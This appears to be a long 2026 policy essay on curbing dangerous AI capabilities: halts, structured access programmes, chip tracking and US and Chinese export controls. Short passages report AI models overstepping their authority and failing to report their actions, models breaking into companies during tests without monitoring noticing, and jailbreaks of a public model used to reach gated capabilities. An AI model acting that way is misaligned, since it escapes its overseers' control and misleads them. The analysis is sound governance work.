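Amodei considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, a company or country that stops alone delays the capability by a few months at best and may let someone less careful take the lead.

In reply to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the commenter RogerDearnaley argued against a company stopping alone. Suppose a company thinks things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is sound given those estimates, but every company can consider itself the safer developer, and the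 argument assumes that a halt would not influence rivals.

An American halt might also slow Chinese companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies held back, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. This argument is good to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying. Chinese developers can also make advances of their own, and no one knows precisely how much of their progress comes from each source. A domestic law would at least bind American companies equally, which removes one reason for each of them to hurry.

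The underlying disagreement is about how much time safety needs. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

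Even an agreement among today's leading developers would need new members over time. As Karnofsky noted, any given capability gets cheaper and easier to produce, so each year more developers would have to refrain from building it.

### If useful skills go too

A general-purpose model usually picks up dangerous skills along with many others as it learns from a huge range of text. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky explains why excluding a dangerous skill beforehand is hard. The developer might not find all the relevant material in the training data, and removing it could make the model worse at ordinary chemistry or biology. If the developer missed something, it might have to repeat an expensive training run. Filtering the data can work for some skills, but often the only sure way to avoid a dangerous capability is not to build the model.

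That could mean giving up a great deal. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt only postpones such benefits, but for some patients they would come too late. In cybersecurity, a halt would also deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

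The objection is much weaker against specialised models. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to find the most toxic molecules it could. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Society would lose little if the law banned building systems for that purpose. Anderljung and colleagues left such narrow models out of their proposal for frontier AI because they thought more targeted laws should cover them.

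A rule can also preserve a model's useful skills by restricting only one use of the model, as Microsoft's proposed boundaries on autonomous research would. But this doesn't help with a general model's knowledge of viruses, which is dual-use.

### If the tests come too late

Evaluators can only test a model that is at least partly built, so a developer may break a rule against building a capability before anyone knows it. Testing can also miss the capability. Karnofsky warns that a model that seems harmless may turn out to be dangerous when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Tests can also suggest a capability the model lacks, because it may pass by having memorised similar tasks.

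The usual proposal is to leave a buffer below the tripwire and take smaller steps between generations. If developers test during training and stop at the first warning signs, they may never cross the tripwire, but they will sometimes stop models that would have been harmless. The buffer has to be wider when capabilities improve faster between tests.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity, which developers can measure during pretraining, is how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but consider it weaker than other ways of slowing AI. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is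 detached from the evaluations people act on. It measures how well a model predicts text in general, which reveals little about whether the model can help make a weapon.

The argument for not building a dangerous capability is weaker, but still holds, when a developer discovers the capability just after training. At that point the developer usually controls the weights and has no customers yet, so it can still delete the weights. The model could already have been stolen, or could have acted on its own during testing, but the danger is much smaller than if the developer had kept the model for years or sold access to millions of people.

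### What a multilateral halt would have to verify

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell if Anthropic's pause was real, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks on post-training anyway. There is no evidence of this, but the question shows why rivals would not rely on one another's announcements. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic itself as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

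The simplest thing to check is how companies use their chips. Lifland and colleagues suggest that during a temporary pause, a government could require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models for users. A longer-lasting version might reserve 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent, so that the auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research.

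A halt that covered only pretraining would leave large gaps. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so inspectors would have to watch post-training too. They would also have to worry about algorithmic improvements that researchers discovered during the halt but had not yet used. A company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly, and a thief could take them to a country outside the agreement.

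Developers may also try to cheat any numerical limit. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, the worst possible score, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but they would need to read the training code and data and try to draw out hidden abilities to catch subtler ones.

In an agreement between countries, governments would also need to know where all the large data centres are, including any the other side has not declared. They would have to agree on a test for the forbidden capability and on what result would stop a training run. They would also need some assurance that existing models were secure, because halting new training would not prevent the theft of their weights.

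Some of the pieces exist within the United States. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". According to Lifland and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other after an accident, but they would need some other way to tell whether the other had started a training run.

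## The case for limiting who gets access

A developer that cannot count on its rivals to hold back may decide to build a dangerous capability anyway and control who uses it. As long as the weights stay private, it can choose its users, monitor what they do and revoke anyone's access. People who defend computer networks can work with the model for a while before attackers have anything as good. If the developer has misjudged the danger, it can restrict access further or end it. Anderljung and Hazell expect the case for such restrictions to grow stronger as developers learn to target them more precisely, because they will block less legitimate use.

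The idea took shape with GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It published larger versions over the next nine months while it looked for misuse, and released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of any. It could not have taken back the weights of any version once they were published. In 2020, it kept the weights of GPT-3 private and let people use the model over the internet. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. He presented it as a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it in-house.

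### From internal use to open sign-up

The tightest restriction is to keep a model inside the company. The developer decides which employees may use it and can withdraw it without letting down any customers.

A developer may decide not to release a model because it fails its safety tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authority and the other of whether it reported its actions. Vetting customers would have done little about either problem, since even an honest customer would have had a model that overstepped its instructions.

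A developer can also give access to a short list of outside partners. It reviews each organisation's work and account security, and it can drop one partner without affecting the rest. These reviews take a lot of staff time, so a developer that wants more users may publish conditions and admit any professional who meets them, after checking identity documents, company registrations and evidence of relevant work. It can later cut off one user or narrow what it permits for a whole class of users.

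In a staged public release, the developer focuses less on who the users are than on what happens when they use the model. If it finds problems, it can stop widening access or return to the previous stage.

The loosest form of limited access is an ordinary online service with private weights and open sign-up. The developer usually asks for little more than an email address and a means of payment, so it has to rely on filters and monitoring. It can still close accounts, tighten the filters or take the model down. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work because the company knows so little about these users, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

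### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a model that its developer declined to sell to the public and shared with chosen defenders instead. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the people responsible for important software to find the flaws first.

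Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a project that began on April 7 with eleven outside partners. They included technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could scan their own code and open-source code for flaws, and stage attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It asked partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

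The first partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

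By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part of the work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the best cyber tools, far more than a list of 200 partners could cover.

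In August, after the June order had interrupted the programme, Anthropic tried a different way of reaching more defenders. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest users are those who can instruct the model directly. The company therefore put Mythos 5 behind Claude Security, a tool that scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot instruct Mythos directly, so cannot ask it to write an attack. Security companies also began building Mythos into their own products in this way. This approach looks like the best answer so far to the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, but it works only where the developer can specify the useful output in advance. A list of flaws would also help an attacker who had stolen the code, so it still matters whose code the customer is scanning.

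In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into the top tier of an expanded verification scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
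| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations seeking either upper tier must confirm that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network connections. A company's own team of test attackers must also supply evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

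All three tiers include Mythos models. So six months after Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a freelance bug hunter could apply for a newer version and hope for an answer in two days. The safeguards for the lowest tier still restrict exploit writing, but access widened very quickly, and this happened about two months before the start of the period in which Anthropic had expected rivals to catch up.

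### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI instead started with large numbers of verified users when it launched its programme in February. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the reasoning with the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The sender may be an owner who wants to repair the code or a thief who has copied it. A filter that checks only the wording must allow both or block both. A developer that also knows who is asking has a better chance of telling them apart.

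In April OpenAI announced that it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved users would get fewer refusals, and those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, which can look for flaws in a program without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) proposes granting access through objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks, and rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

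Approved security vendors have been able to build GPT-5.5 into their products since June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In August, OpenAI split its security programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

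OpenAI was much more selective with its next cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. It announced the model on November 5 and released it first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could supercharge cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model had written working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI raised its cyber rating from "High" to "Critical" and said it would later open the model to all Daybreak Red customers.

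The two companies' access policies have therefore become more alike. Anthropic began with hand-picked partners and now accepts verified individuals. OpenAI began with mass verification but now releases its strongest cyber model to a select group first. Both seem to have concluded that an identity check is enough for some capabilities but not for the most dangerous ones.

### Who chooses the users, and who gets left out

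By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power over the security industry, because firms with the model may find flaws and build products that firms without it can't. The AI companies also make money from selective access. A developer could favour its big customers and call the decision a safety measure, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

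Published criteria reduce this problem. Applicants for Red Team Access can read which certificates count, and rejected applicants can apply again after seven days. But Anthropic also judges the second application, and its published rules describe no appeal to anyone else. In April the company suggested that, in the medium term, it might be ideal for an independent body to do this kind of work. Six months later Anthropic was still running the checks itself, with the US government helping to review the top tier.

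Giving the government more say would make the choice more accountable in one way, but officials have their own interests. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. Officials apparently worried that the model would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. In the second case, the government was acting as a customer protecting its own supply. The later quarrel over Anthropic's South Korean partner suggests that the company and the government had never properly settled who had the final say.

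O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford the compliance work, while small defenders, such as the open-source projects those companies depend on, have no budget for it. This is a good point, because a flaw in a volunteer's code can expose every company that uses it. OpenAI offers open-source projects free security scanning and says it has reached more than 1,000 of them. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security in August, and in October Anthropic (2026) launched free regular scans by its strongest models for projects that ask for them. The price of Mythos has also fallen by about two-thirds since April, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. These measures address much of the cost, but volunteers still have to find time to read the results and repair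 the code.

Foreign institutions can now apply too, but their main difficulty, more than money or paperwork, is that Washington could cut them off again. The June order ended access for every foreign user with one letter. A European bank or power company that builds its defences around an American model has to accept that risk.

### Leaks, theft and jailbreaks

Restricted access also fails if unapproved people reach the model. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release, having gained access partly because one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic now requires multi-factor authentication even for its lowest tier of verified users, who must also replace their access keys at least every seven days so that a stolen key soon stops working.

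Supporters answer that the developer can at least watch what people do with the model, which is impossible with downloaded weights. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the use of its permissive models where it cannot see the traffic, especially through other companies' platforms. But some customers of Anthropic's verification programme were already exempt from all data retention, and they can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic plans to cover them with automated monitoring of data stored on their own systems. Monitoring is also less effective against brief misuse. A long intrusion produces many suspicious requests, but a user who asks for one exploit may already have it when the developer closes the account.

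If someone stole the weights, the developer would lose all of these controls, and vetting customers does nothing to prevent theft. But a developer that sells a model to everybody has the same weights to protect, so the danger of theft is a reason to improve security or not build the model at all, and only a weak reason to abandon restricted access. Restricting access also helps a little against distillation, because a rival has fewer accounts through which to copy the unfiltered model.

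Jailbreaks are a more serious problem for the present arrangement. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which is limited to vetted users, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Someone who gets past Fable's filters may therefore gain much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. In April the public had no version of Mythos Preview to jailbreak, but since Fable 5 came out in June, the restriction on Mythos has been only as effective as Fable's filters.

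### Models in use behind closed doors

A model withheld from the public may still be in use inside the company that built it. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that in early 2026 the top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) of the evaluation group Apollo Research warned that companies first use their most advanced systems internally, where governance "appears absent". In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

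The incidents of 2026 support this demand, because a company that vets its customers carefully can still be careless with its own staff's experiments. Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI told reporters in September that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and without their safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring and filters Anthropic uses on its public versions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

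Publishing models sooner would not solve this, since companies would still have newer ones in the laboratory. Testers sometimes need to switch off refusals and filters to measure what a model can do, but they have less excuse for running it without monitoring or in an environment it can escape. Giving outside testers access would also help. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute to test its abilities and safeguards.

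Governments could also require companies to report what they do with their models internally. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* cites a proposal for a single reporting standard that would satisfy California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the European Union's code of practice. Regulators would then learn about a powerful model during the weeks when only employees can use it.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would go further and let companies use only publicly released models for their AI research. The rule would remove the advantage of keeping a strong model secret and let the public see roughly what the researchers were working with. But it would also reward companies for releasing models early. To use Mythos Preview in its research, Anthropic would have had to release it to the public two months before judging that its safeguards were ready.

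## The case for state controls modelled on weapons nonproliferation

A government can set rules for every AI developer on its territory, while a company that vets its users controls only its own models. Governments can also work together to set rules for the few companies that make advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat AI much as they treat the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

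### Common ground between rivals

The United States and China compete over AI, but neither wants a terrorist group to have a model that can design a virus or shut down a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think the two can cooperate against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They point out that Washington has worked with both Moscow and Beijing to control weapons of mass destruction for its own protection. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped to contain Russia's unsecured uranium and chemical weapons, which threatened everyone. If Washington began to treat AI chips like the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, Beijing might do the same.

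Their use of the Nonproliferation Treaty is less convincing. They credit it with uniting powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but governments wrote the 1968 treaty mainly to stop more states from getting the bomb. It was 2004 before the UN Security Council required all states to keep such weapons from terrorists. Under the treaty, countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons were promised civilian nuclear technology in return. An AI agreement might need its own bargain, since countries without frontier models would be agreeing to go without something useful.

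The paper also proposes a form of deterrence in which great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. A government could reject that idea and still track chips. Deterrence is meant to influence what a rival state chooses to do. Terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what terrorists can do by controlling chips, guarding model weights and putting safeguards on models the public can use.

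### Tracking the chips

Hendrycks and colleagues start with chips because a model's performance on standard tests has a correlation above 95 percent with the computing power used to train it. Good algorithms and data matter too, but people can send those by email. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

Under the proposal, anyone selling advanced chips would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale and move. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would let them keep checking between visits. Inspectors would also use satellite images to look for undeclared data centres. When owners reported chips as broken or obsolete, inspectors would verify that the chips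 had been disposed of and not secretly resold.

Manufacturers could add controls to chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware. A chip can estimate its location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to identify the country, so a smuggled chip could switch itself off. A chip could also need regular authorisation to keep working, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make it hard to assemble smuggled chips into a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but do not think they could replace inspections.

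The plan would do most to slow a state or company that wanted to train its own frontier model. A terrorist group would probably use a model that somebody else had trained, which takes far fewer chips, and it could rent them. Tracking chips helps against terrorists mainly by limiting the number of developers who might publish a dangerous model or let someone steal it.

### Guarding the weights

Information security covers both weights and research ideas. Companies would give access to the weights only to employees who need it, and would guard against insiders as well as hackers. Some insiders might leak a model because they believe everyone should have the technology. Governments would help companies vet new staff, share what they know about foreign hacking methods, and require companies to have outsiders test their defences.

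Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for company security that stops well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but not the best state hackers. They think keeping out those hackers could take years and would mean removing many foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. This lower standard fits their main concern, since a rival superpower that stole a model would probably keep it to itself. It is less reassuring if the thief later publishes the model or if other people steal it again.

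They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be much worse than a rival state stealing it. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the level of an expert virologist. Publicly released models may already have passed that level. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had nearly matched the company's best closed model on its test of bioweapons knowledge. The test score does not prove that the model could do an expert's work, but a treaty that took several years to negotiate would probably need a higher threshold.

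### Safeguards without a licence

Companies would also have to stop misuse of the models they offer to the public. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend refusal training, filters and identity checks, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous new user could not. They want mandatory government tests of these safeguards, partly because much of the knowledge needed to test for weapons risks is classified.

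They depart from the nuclear model by opposing licensing for AI developers, because best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the experts to keep up. Instead, they would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause significant harm. Each developer would then have a reason to improve its safeguards without waiting for a regulator. Liability is a weaker incentive when the harm is very large, because a company can lose no more than it owns. It also depends on a court being able to enforce a judgment against the developer.

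### Uranium, chemicals and viruses

The weapons analogy combines several materials that behave very differently.

| Item | Hard to obtain? | Can inspectors count it? | Can a holder copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, it takes enrichment plants or reactors | Yes, by weight | No |
| Chemical precursors | Often not, since many have industrial uses | Yes, but legal trade is large | Only by manufacturing more |
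| Pathogens | Depends on the pathogen; some occur in nature | Poorly, because a tiny sample can be enough | Yes, they reproduce |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, few companies can make them | Yes, one at a time | No |
| Model weights | Expensive to produce, free once published | No | Yes, at almost no cost |

Chips are the closest match to uranium. Both require difficult industrial processes that few organisations have mastered, and an inspector can check whether the amount in a building matches the records. Unlike uranium, chips can be used remotely, so a customer can rent them on another continent, and they have far more legitimate users. The amount of uranium a bomb needs changes slowly, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year. This fall is Helen Toner's main objection to policies of this kind.

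Controls on chemical precursors are a better model for regulating the ordinary trade in chips. Governments cannot ban a chemical that factories need, so they ask who is buying it, how much and for what. The chip licences that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would work the same way.

Weights are more like pathogens, because one stolen or published copy can become any number of copies, and counting the known ones doesn't show how many others exist. Governments have had to control pathogens through rules about who may work with them and what information may circulate. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that such rules, meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons, may be increasing the danger from them.

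Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* rejects the comparison with uranium and says AI is closer to malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt. The essay recommends focusing on the places where people use models, such as cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. That makes sense for a model on a company's servers, but someone running a downloaded copy on private hardware uses none of these services, so the advice does not solve the hardest part of the problem either.

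### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to stop software from spreading before. Into the 1990s, it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Many sold foreign customers a weakened version. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him but dropped the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which people abroad could scan back into a computer.

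The government gave up most of the controls in 2000. They had cost American companies sales and left many foreign customers with poor security, while anyone determined to get strong encryption could find it. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the weakened encryption and that attackers could trick some browsers into using it.

Supporters of AI controls can reply that frontier training depends on scarce hardware, while encryption never did. One person could write PGP at home, and any personal computer could run it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers training frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. A data centre of that size needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, so a government could find one even though it had no hope of finding every copy of PGP.

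This reply is a good one for chips and training, but it doesn't work for weights that are already published, because people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP. The encryption precedent is therefore a strong argument against trying to recall an open-weight model, but a weak one against tracking chips.

During the encryption fight, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing. The comparison with model weights is imperfect, because weights are long lists of numbers that no one can read as text. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. Those would probably be narrow criteria, quick decisions and access to a court.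 The June order against Anthropic included none of these, though it restricted the use of a model rather than the publication of its weights.

### What controls can reach after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that many users must go through and that a government can supervise.

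A downloadable model file is a poor point of control. An essay in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and events in June gave some support to this view, when two models were released that an American export rule could not have stopped. The day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised its borderless access, according to Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

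A government has more influence just before publication. It can require a developer to get a licence before uploading the weights, so that one refusal replaces millions of attempts to block downloads. But it can only require this of developers within its jurisdiction. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model, an American refusal delays the spread of that capability by little more than the time between the two releases.

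Hardware is another possible chokepoint, at least for the biggest models, because most people would have to rent the chips to run them. Governments could make cloud companies check who their customers are and investigate signs of misuse. These checks would miss anyone who owned enough hardware, and anyone using a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away weights to sell related products and services and make foreign customers dependent. If so, other governments can restrict those services even though they cannot control the weights. They can also tell their own contractors which models to avoid. Such rules might reduce a country's dependence on a foreign supplier, but they would have little effect on a criminal, who needs neither a service contract nor government work.

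### American controls on chips and weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department introduced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also set controls on the weights of some closed models but exempted open models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the controls on weights as new. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system.

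Since then, US policy on chip exports has both loosened and tightened. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, relaxed its treatment of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its default had been to refuse licences to send such chips to China, but in January it began considering each application on its merits. In May, Quartz (2026) reports, BIS issued a reminder that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, amid concern that Chinese AI companies might have been getting advanced chips through their operations in places like Malaysia.

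On November 19 the government closed a larger gap, which had let Chinese companies that could not import chips rent them in third countries. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. An operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centres, and the rule still applies if the operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Exporters also need licences for advanced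 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule is a step towards knowing where chips are and who uses them, as Hendrycks and colleagues wanted. But it sorts users by nationality, and its threshold is far above what someone would need to run a stolen or downloaded model. A criminal renting a few dozen chips through a company in a friendly country would fall far below it. The government is using a nonproliferation tool mostly to stay ahead of a rival state. This may be worthwhile, though another essay in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

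The same rule abolished the Biden administration's export classification for model weights. Five months after using export law to take two models offline, the government had tightened its control over chips but no longer had a standing export category written for weights.

American officials have also turned their attention to the use of Chinese models in the United States. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Uren thought the aim was to protect investment in American frontier AI. The Record reported that on November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work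 and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to compete with them. Excluding the Chinese models could protect important systems from a supplier that Washington distrusts. But building up American open models could add to the supply of capable models that no one can recall, unless the developers held back the most dangerous ones.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software flaws. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry warns that the malicious-code technology could endanger China and humanity if non-state actors got hold of it. The ministry also called on countries to work together on the risks of AI spreading and escaping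 control. This is very close to the common interest that Hendrycks and colleagues described. In September, China and the United States had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Other parts of the draft have more to do with keeping valuable technology Chinese. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April.

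The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations of computing, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The last condition depends on a model's rank, so the list of restricted models would change as more capable models appeared, even if the danger from each model stayed the same. The draft sets thresholds for agents by what they can do. One covers systems that can break a task into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90 percent of them, and another covers systems that can choose reliably among 200 or more outside tools.

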